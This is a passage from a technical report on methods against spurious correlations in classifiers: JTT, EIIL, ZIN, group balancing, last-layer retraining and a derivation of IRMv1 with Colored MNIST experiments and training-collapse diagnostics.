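JTT seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups. When Liu and colleagues swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (from 86.7% to 86%). Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered that accuracy to 80.7%, even though the background is a correct clue for them. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data, so part of the benefit came from balancing waterbirds and landbirds.

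Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO. It also beat CVaR on all four, although both methods put more weight on examples with high losses. CVaR reselects those examples at every step, whereas JTT selects them once. On Waterbirds, CVaR's selection sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Recomputing JTT's error set every 10 passes gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when recomputing it every 50.

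The length of the first training run matters too. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes over the training data worked well. A model trained for much longer memorises the data and makes few mistakes to collect.

### Searching for environments

IRM needs environments, which an error set doesn't directly provide. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) infers them using a reference model, usually one trained with ERM. It splits the training data so that this model violates IRM's constraint as much as possible, then trains a new model on the split using IRM or Group DRO.

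To measure the violation, we multiply the reference model's output $f(x)$ by a number $w$. If the model is optimal in an environment, a small change in $w$ from 1 doesn't lower the risk there, so the derivative is zero. EIIL gives example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to one environment and makes the derivative

$$\left|\,\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\, \ell\big(w f(x_i), y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right|$$

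as large as it can, along with the same expression for the other environment, which uses $1-q_i$.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data, so a reference model that uses only colour predicts 0.7 or −0.7. With half the squared error as the loss, each example's derivative is $f(f-Y)$, which is −0.21 when colour matches the label and 1.19 when it doesn't. The expression above is largest when one environment contains all the examples where colour matches and the other contains the rest. Its value is then 0.18, compared with 0.035 for the original environments. Colour always matches the label in one new environment and never in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both, so IRM ignores colour.

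Creager and colleagues found the same on the full Colored MNIST. Test accuracy was 13.8% for ERM, 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 68.4% with the inferred ones. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups.

EIIL works only if the reference model relies on the spurious feature. In a version of Colored MNIST with fewer than 10% of the labels flipped, instead of 25%, shape predicted the label better than colour did. ERM then learned shape and did well on the test, while EIIL, which is designed to undo whatever the reference model has learned, failed.

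### What pooled data cannot show

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this weakness is unavoidable for any method that sees only pooled inputs and labels. In the two-bit example, shape is equally reliable in both training environments and colour is not. Now imagine a different process in which colour is right 85% of the time in both, and shape 80% in one and 70% in the other. If we pool equal amounts of data from the two environments, both processes give exactly the same result:

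| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The invariant feature is shape in the original process and colour in the alternative. An algorithm given only this table must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues show that we can construct a similar alternative for other distributions.

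They also built the alternative dataset with real digits. EIIL's test accuracy was 67.2% on the usual Colored MNIST but 17.8% on the new version. For ERM, the figures were 14.5% and 80.1%. IRM with the true environments did well on both, at 66.4% and 84.7%.

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. It learns a function $\rho$ that assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, or divides it between them, using $Z$ alone. The objective is

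$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K} \; R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^K \Big[R_{\rho_k}(w\circ\Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big],$$

where $R_{\rho_k}$ is the risk in environment $k$. Each bracket measures how much better a classifier trained for that environment alone would do than the shared classifier $w$. If the shared classifier is already optimal there, the bracket is zero. The algorithm looks for the split that makes these differences largest and for features that keep them small.

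Given some further assumptions, ZIN selects the invariant features if and only if two conditions hold. First, once the invariant features are known, no split on $Z$ can help to predict the label. Second, every spurious feature must change its relation to the label under at least one split. EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns each example to an environment individually and can use the label to do so. A direct cause or effect of the label is also unsuitable as $Z$. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and some linear models, but not neural networks that learn features from pixels.

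The experimental results are consistent with these conditions. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA, where gender was the misleading attribute. ERM's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%. ZIN did no better than ERM when $Z$ was a single other attribute, such as whether the person looked young. With seven attributes, ZIN reached 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels.

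In a second task, the models classified land cover in Africa after training on data from elsewhere. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy, ZIN with location as $Z$ reached 66.1%, and ZIN with climate variables reached 62.5%. Climate variables help to predict land cover, so they violate the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without extra information, so its assumption about the reference model may well have held here.

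In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) develop a related objective that also learns the penalty's strength during training. They report better results than with a fixed strength in most of their tests.

### Balancing the data

If the training data do have group labels, one can discard examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared this with more elaborate methods on the same four datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. The fourth column below shows the results when they chose by average accuracy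 instead, which requires no group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy (%) | Same, chosen without group labels (%) | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 39 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 74 |
| Equal weight for each class | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 39 |
| Equal weight for each group | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 33 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 5 |
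| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 39 |

JTT barely outperformed ERM here, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported an average gain of 16 points. Most of the difference arises because ERM did better in this comparison. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 47.2% in the earlier study, although both teams chose settings by worst-group accuracy. A wider search for ERM's settings may therefore achieve much of JTT's apparent gain.

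Group DRO's lead over cutting the groups to equal size comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% against 68.9%. On average over the other three datasets, cutting the groups did slightly better. Only 7% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain the misleading negation words, but equalising the groups means discarding about 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is too much data to lose to remove such a mild pattern, and that Group DRO can correct for it more gently.

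The results of discarding data also depend less on regularisation. When the researchers considered only weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for groups of equal size, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for equal group weights. A large model can ignore the weights, as explained earlier, but it can't memorise images that have been removed from the training data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing helps a max-margin linear classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The most extreme examples determine such a classifier's boundary, and a larger group usually has more of them.

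Giving each class equal weight requires no group labels but still changes the balance of the groups. In CelebA, only 15% of people have blond hair, so equal class weights raise the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. In MultiNLI, the classes are already the same size, and worst-group accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than with ERM. Cutting the classes to equal size is riskier because it may discard much of a rare group by chance, and its worst-group accuracy averaged 69.6%, below ERM's.

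### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network classifier is a linear function that turns the features from earlier layers into a score for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM, discards this layer and fits a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. The small dataset comes from the validation data, so the training data need no group labels. The new layer is fitted by logistic regression, and only the regularisation strength needs tuning. To use more of the data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

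DFR can work only if ERM has already learned useful features, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it had. They evaluated an ERM model trained on Waterbirds on test images whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained entirely on birds with grey backgrounds. A model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey ones. Both models recognised the birds well but relied too much on the background.

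On this dataset, the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the bird adds 2 to the waterbird score and the background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If a new last layer reduces the background's contribution to a fifth of its original size, the total is 1.4 and the prediction is correct.

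The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs and may have learned to recognise birds from them. The researchers therefore ran another test on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new classifier fitted to their features could still classify the bottom half well if it showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. At 95% and 99%, it could classify all three kinds of picture well. So ERM can fail to learn the invariant feature, but mainly when the spurious one is much simpler and always matches the label in training.

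Retraining one layer also can't correct every bias. Image classifiers often rely on texture more than shape. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

The table compares worst-group accuracies for the main methods, including Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a method for partly labelled data. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes SSA as using a small set of group labels to train a model that predicts the groups, then running Group DRO with the predictions.

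| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | One training run |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | Two runs |
| EIIL with Group DRO | Tuning | 78.7 | – | – | 67.0 | Two runs and a search for environments |
| SSA | Tuning, predicting groups | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 | A model of the groups, then Group DRO |
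| Groups cut to equal size | Training, tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – | One run on 3–5% of the data |
| Group DRO | Training, tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 | One run |
| DFR | Tuning, last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | One ERM run and a logistic regression |

The EIIL figures are from Creager and colleagues, and the others are from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Ordinary training can do better than the ERM row shows, because those models were tuned without group labels. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM with group labels and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds. Group DRO takes more compute to tune than DFR, because each new setting requires training the whole network again, whereas DFR repeats only the logistic regression.

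Later studies found that retraining the last layer can help even without a balanced dataset. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, but it didn't seem to occur within the usual length of training. Group balance was a better explanation, since retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the retraining data had the same group proportions as the training data.

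Methods that appear to do without group labels change this balance indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM model assigned to the correct class. At $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$. As with JTT's error set, much of the extra weight goes to the rare groups. Hill and colleagues used ResNet50 and BERT, as the earlier studies did, so their results may not hold for current pretrained models.

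Fitting only the last layer also means that it takes little compute to calculate how each example's weight affects the final model. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses this calculation to learn a separate weight for every example.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, combine last-layer retraining with inferred environments. During training, their method measures how much closer each example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's. It splits the data at the median of this difference and applies an invariance penalty to the two halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy after retraining, since a version that performs poorly beforehand may have the best features. The researchers report an average worst-group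 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same labels. However, they took the competing figures from other papers, and differences in tuning can easily exceed three points, as ERM's results on CelebA show.

### Group labels for tuning

JTT and EIIL train without group labels but still use them to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning for the average usually led to longer training and weaker regularisation, which can leave the example weights with little effect on the network.

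Group labels can be more useful in the validation data than in the training data. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, ERM with group labels only in validation averaged 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for Group DRO with group labels only in training. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled validation data should also use it to train part of the model, as DFR does.

A small labelled set can be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images from the balanced validation data, but only 76.0% with half as many. A random sample of 119 training images would contain only one or two waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group.

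Some recent work still relies on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every model it compares, including those from methods designed to work without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proposes using the model's own uncertainty to detect spurious features without the labels.

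Labelling a validation set also requires someone to suspect the misleading attribute. If nobody does, weighting the classes equally is a reasonable choice. This method did better than both ERM and JTT in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues when no group labels were used at all.

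## Training for invariance with IRM

IRM requires a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment. Finding one is a bi-level problem, with one optimisation inside another. To check whether a candidate $\Phi$ satisfies the constraint, we must solve a separate training problem in each environment, and repeat this after every change to $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplify the problem in several steps to obtain IRMv1, a single loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

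### From a constraint to a penalty

The first step replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight on this penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective is just the total risk.

To find a suitable $D$, suppose that the loss is squared error and the classifier is linear. The best classifier for environment $e$ is then the least-squares solution,

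$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big].$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance $\lVert w - w^e_\Phi \rVert^2$, but it fails even on the three-variable model from the first section, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Let $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the noise in $X_2$ have variance 1. Suppose the representation consists of $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and the classifier is $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only $X_1$. This classifier is optimal only if $c = 0$, because for any other $c$, using $X_2$ would lower the risk. A good penalty should therefore guide training towards $c = 0$.

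With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best classifier for a nonzero $c$ is $\left(\tfrac{1}{11}, \tfrac{10}{11c}\right)$, and its squared distance from $(1,0)$ is about $0.826\,(1 + 1/c^2)$. The table compares this distance with the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues chose instead.

| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
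| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The distance jumps from zero to enormous values as soon as $c$ differs from zero, because a tiny feature needs a huge weight to have any effect. A training run that starts at $c = 1$ therefore reduces the distance by increasing $c$, which moves it away from the solution.

The matrix inverse causes this problem, so the second step removes it. The least-squares solution is the $w$ that satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. Instead of solving them, we can measure how badly a given $w$ violates them:

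$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big] \Big\rVert^2 .$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. In the example it equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and decreases towards $c = 0$ from either side.

### Fixing the classifier at 1

We can shrink the new penalty without making the model any more invariant. If we multiply all the features by $\gamma$ and divide the classifier by $\gamma$, the predictions stay the same, but $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ changes by a factor of $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ falls to 1% of its previous value, although the model still uses the same spurious features.

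Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$. This doesn't restrict the predictor, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. They also prove that, for linear models, $w$ can be as simple as the number 1. The representation then has a single output, $\Phi(x) = v^\top x$, which is already the prediction. Their theorem says that, for convex and differentiable risks, a linear predictor $v$ is invariant across a set of environments if and only if

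$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The left-hand side is the derivative that EIIL uses, the rate at which the risk changes as we scale up the whole predictor. If this derivative is zero and the risk is convex, no other scale does better, so 1 is the best classifier on top of the single feature $v^\top x$. Conversely, scaling an optimal classifier can't lower the risk, so the derivative is zero.

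With half the squared error as the loss, $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ for $w = 1$ is the square of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, which is the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. We can take that derivative for any differentiable loss, and this gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

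For yes-or-no classification with cross-entropy, $\Phi$ outputs a score $h$, the model converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-h})$ that the label is 1, and the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[(p - Y)h]$. The derivative is positive if the model is overconfident in that environment and negative if it is underconfident. Suppose a model of Colored MNIST uses only colour, which is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Both derivatives would be zero if the model were 90% confident in the first and 80% in the second, but the images don't show which environment they came from. Shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so a model that uses only shape can be 75% confident everywhere, with scores of about 1.10 and −1.10, and its penalty is then zero in both.

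The penalty isn't convex, even for linear models, so the result of training can depend on the starting point. A model that always outputs zero also has no penalty, because multiplying zero by a different $w$ changes nothing. If the label is more common in some environments than in others, this model isn't invariant under the original definition. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule it out, but left open whether other predictors that aren't invariant could have both low risk and a low penalty.

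### Estimating the penalty from batches

The penalty is the square of an average, and squaring an estimate from a small batch overestimates it on average. If $\hat g$ is the derivative measured on a batch and $g$ is its true value, then $\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g)$. For the shape-only model just described, the true derivative is zero, but on batches of 100 images the squared estimate averages about 0.0023. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the weighted penalty averages about 23, while the cross-entropy is below 1.

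Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by taking two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying their derivatives. The errors in the two derivatives are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat g_A\, \hat g_B] = g^2$, although the product is still noisy and can be negative. An outline of the algorithm follows.

```
w = 1                                  # never updated
repeat:
    risk = 0; penalty = 0
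    for each training environment:
        draw two random batches A and B
        risk_A = mean loss of w * phi(x) on A
        risk_B = mean loss of w * phi(x) on B
        g_A = derivative of risk_A with respect to w
        g_B = derivative of risk_B with respect to w
        risk    += (risk_A + risk_B) / 2
        penalty += g_A * g_B
    update phi by gradient descent on risk + lambda * penalty
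```

The number $w$ is there only so that the program can differentiate with respect to it. To update $\Phi$, the program must differentiate $g_A$ and $g_B$ again, with respect to the parameters of $\Phi$. Standard deep-learning software can do this automatically.

### How large the penalty weight has to be

The three-variable model shows how $\lambda$ affects the solution. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, and the predictor is $aX_1 + bX_2$. The setup comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, but the numbers below are this report's own arithmetic. With half the squared error, the risk and the derivative in an environment are

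$$R = \tfrac12\big[\sigma^2(1-a-b)^2 + \sigma^2(1-b)^2 + b^2\big], \qquad g = \sigma^2\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big] + b^2 .$$

ERM on the pooled data gives $a = 1/16$ and $b = 15/16$. Its risks are 0.459 and 0.479, a total of 0.94. Its derivatives are 0.293 in the first environment and −0.293 in the second, so its predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second. The squared derivatives add up to a penalty of 0.17. The causal predictor, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, has risks of 5 and 10, a total of 15, and a penalty of zero.

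IRMv1 therefore prefers the causal predictor to the ERM predictor only if

$$\lambda > \frac{15 - 0.9375}{0.1717} \approx 82 .$$

Passing this threshold isn't enough, because other predictors lie between the two. At $\lambda = 82$, those two predictors each have a total loss of about 15, but $0.61X_1 + 0.58X_2$ has a loss of 5.4. The next table gives the predictor with the lowest loss for several values of $\lambda$.

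| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 82 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 13.1 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The last row follows from the formula for $g$, because $g$ can be zero for two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b$ is zero and $a$ is 0 or 1. The causal predictor has a total risk of 15 and the zero predictor 30, so IRMv1 approaches the causal predictor as $\lambda$ grows.

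The weight $b$ on the spurious variable $X_2$ shrinks slowly as $\lambda$ grows. When $b$ is small, we can adjust $a$ so that the total penalty is only about $0.2b^4$, while the risk falls by about $30b$. Minimising the risk plus $\lambda$ times the penalty then gives $b \approx (37.5/\lambda)^{1/3}$, so reducing $b$ by a factor of ten requires a $\lambda$ about a thousand times as large. The example program that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a similar model is consistent with this. It multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which amounts to $\lambda = 100{,}000$, and it runs for 50,000 steps.

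A value of $\lambda$ that works for one regression problem may be useless for another. If we measure $Y$ in centimetres instead of metres, the squared-error risk grows by a factor of 10,000 and the penalty by a factor of 100 million, so $\lambda$ has to shrink by a factor of 10,000 to have the same effect.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a larger version of this model, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. They varied it in three ways: some versions had hidden variables that influenced everything else, some mixed the causes and effects so that no single input was a pure cause, and some changed which noise differed between environments. Each of three training environments supplied 1,000 examples. In all eight combinations, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM, often by orders of magnitude. The causal method of Peters and colleagues tended to reject most variables,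 including true causes. The problems were linear, and the environments differed strongly, with a noise parameter that ranged from 0.2 to 5. Arjovsky and colleagues also used one of the three environments to choose $\lambda$.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST was the first test of IRMv1 on images. Colour predicts the label more reliably than shape does in the training data, but it usually indicates the wrong label in the test data. Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels and then choose each image's colour based on the resulting label, so colour carries information about the label errors that shape does not.

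| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 avoided most of ERM's loss of accuracy but was still six points behind a model given no colour information. Its test accuracy also varied more over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.6 for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues also measured how often images with a given model score had the label 1. This frequency differed less between training environments for IRMv1 than for ERM, except at extreme scores. They suspected that too few images had extreme scores to estimate small differences between the environments.

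Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) repeated the experiment in *Fishr*, a paper on a later method, and also tested the trained models on greyscale images. IRMv1 correctly classified 65.6% of the test images with reversed colours and 66.1% of the greyscale ones, so it had learned to ignore colour. ERM correctly classified only 14.0% of the coloured images but 71.0% of the greyscale ones, so it had learned to recognise the shapes, and did so better than IRMv1, but relied on colour instead whenever it was present. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same with birds and backgrounds.

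### Running it

The published result depends on carefully chosen settings. Ramé and colleagues report that the original team picked them by random search over 50 trials. The model is a small three-layer network. For the first 190 steps $\lambda$ is low, so training is close to ERM. Then $\lambda$ jumps to about 91,257 and stays there until training ends after 501 steps. Each batch has 25,000 images, half of the training data. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used a similar schedule, with $\lambda = 1$ for 100 steps and 10,000 for the remaining 400.

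Large batches are necessary because the penalty weight also multiplies chance errors, and the two-batch estimate removes the bias they cause but not the noise. For the ideal shape-only model, random variation among 25,000 images gives a squared derivative of about 0.000009. Multiplied by the penalty weight of 91,257, this becomes 0.8, which exceeds the model's cross-entropy of 0.56. With 250 images, it would be 83.

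*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt on GitHub to reproduce the experiment, describes how training fails when the penalty is too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the model behaves like one trained with ERM, with a training accuracy above 80% and a test accuracy of about 10%. If it is too strong, the model gives the same output for every image, and its accuracy stays at 50% in all environments. The programmer got close to the published figures after trying many settings, but training remained unstable and depended on the random seed.

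A rough calculation suggests why a collapsed model can't recover. Take a model that outputs a score of $t$ or $-t$ according to shape. At $t = 0$ it has collapsed, and at $t = 1.10$ it is the ideal shape-only model. The penalty is zero at both points, but between them the squared derivative rises to about 0.0041, near $t = 0.52$. With $\lambda = 91{,}257$, this adds about 370 to the loss in each environment, while moving all the way from 0 to 1.10 lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.13. Gradient descent won't cross this barrier, and a new network usually starts with small scores, on the collapsed side. A warm-up with little or no penalty lets the scores grow first. The GitHub version's author considered this the most important trick, although that version raises the penalty gradually instead of in one jump.

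Collapse is easy to miss from test results alone. A constant output is right half the time on Colored MNIST, far better than ERM's 17%. Test loss can mislead in the same way. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 ended with a cross-entropy of 0.69 on two versions of Colored MNIST, in both training and test, with no variation between runs. A model that assigns a probability of one half to everything has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$. ERM's test losses were 1.44 and 0.73, so the apparently collapsed models scored better than ERM on both versions. Enforcing the same constraint in a different way lowered the training losses to 0.62 and 0.17, so the task itself didn't make collapse unavoidable.

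A collapse shows up in the training environments as an accuracy equal to the share of the most common class, a cross-entropy stuck at the value for a constant guess, a penalty very close to zero, and scores that barely differ from one image to another. The last sign is the most reliable, since a good invariant model also has a small penalty but its scores do vary between images.

Deciding when to stop training is a separate problem. The GitHub version stops when accuracy is acceptable in all environments, including the test environment. Its author admits that this is bad practice but found no principled rule that uses only the training environments, and suggests holding out another environment for this decision. That would require data from at least four environments: two for training, one for deciding when to stop and one for the final test.

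### Changing the data

Choe and colleagues varied Colored MNIST to find out what IRMv1's performance depends on. They first changed the difference in colour error between the training environments while keeping the average at 20%. IRM can't identify colour as spurious if there is no difference. With any difference, IRMv1 did better than ERM, and it did better than chance once the difference was at least 5 percentage points. As the difference grew, its test accuracy approached the 70.6% of a greyscale model.

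This helps to explain a failure that Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues reported in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020). They ran the original IRM code on another set of coloured digits, and it never did better than ERM, even after they replaced the network with one better suited to images. A greyscale model worked perfectly. In their data, each digit had two colours that no other digit shared. One pair of environments mixed these colours in proportions of 60:40 and 40:60, but colour still identified the digit perfectly in both. Colour therefore satisfied IRM's constraint, so the constraint gave no basis for discarding it. For IRM to discard colour, the relation between colour and label must change across environments, and here only the frequency of the colours changed.

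In practice, the relation between the invariant feature and the label may also vary a little. Choe and colleagues tested this by giving the two training environments different rates of label error, with an average of 25%. When the rates differed by 5 points, IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. When they differed by 10 points, the same gap as between the colour error rates, accuracy fell to about 50%. With still larger differences, IRMv1 relied more on colour and its results approached ERM's. IRMv1 seems to rely on whichever feature is more stable, so small violations of invariance do little harm as long as the spurious feature varies more.

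Adding environments made little difference to test accuracy, which was 70.1% with two, 69.6% with three and 68.4% with ten, while the largest difference in colour error stayed at 20 points. Linear theory, by contrast, requires the number of environments to grow with the number of inputs.

The next table gives test accuracies for other variations, including one with text. With more than two classes, each class has its own colour, and $w$ becomes a vector of ones with one entry per class.

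| Variation | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | No spurious feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| 5 classes | 41.0 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| 10 classes | 39.2 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Colour less reliable than shape | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| No label errors | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 30.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |

IRMv1's lead over ERM shrinks as the number of classes grows. Choe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work less well when it sums squared derivatives over many outputs, since it treats all of them alike.

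In the text task, a model classified sentences as positive or negative. The researchers replaced the final punctuation so that positive sentences usually ended in a full stop and negative ones in an exclamation mark, then reversed this pattern for testing. IRMv1 nearly matched a model trained without the misleading punctuation. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the settings with the best worst-case accuracy across three test sets, including the reversed one. Each test set also had only about 290 sentences, so sampling error alone is nearly three percentage points. The model was a small network that averages word vectors and ignores word order, so the result is little evidence of how IRMv1 would perform on larger language models.

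ERM beat IRMv1 only when there were no label errors, and IRMv1 needed 10,000 steps instead of 500 to get that close. Ramé and colleagues ran the same comparison with the settings chosen for the original task, and the gap was wider, at 91.8% for ERM and 82.2% for IRMv1. Choe and colleagues suspect that shape was so informative that the difference in colour between the environments was too small to matter. Another possible reason is that the penalty can almost vanish when there are no label errors. A network can then classify every training image correctly and with high confidence, which makes $(p - Y)h$ close to zero for each image in every environment, whichever features the network uses.

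## When IRM finds the invariant predictor and when it fails

IRMv1 can fail because training goes wrong, as it often does on Colored MNIST, or because the best solution to its training problem isn't the invariant predictor. Most theorems about IRM isolate the second cause by assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

### How many environments a linear model needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee for a model with two sets of hidden variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. In environment $e$, the label is $Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \epsilon^e$, where the noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. $Z_2$ can be related to $Z_1$ and to the noise in any way, which makes it useful for prediction but unreliable. We observe $d$ inputs $X^e$, each a linear mixture of the hidden variables, and some linear function of the inputs recovers $Z_1$. A vector $v^*$ therefore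 satisfies $v^{*\top}X^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e$ in every environment, and this vector is the invariant predictor.

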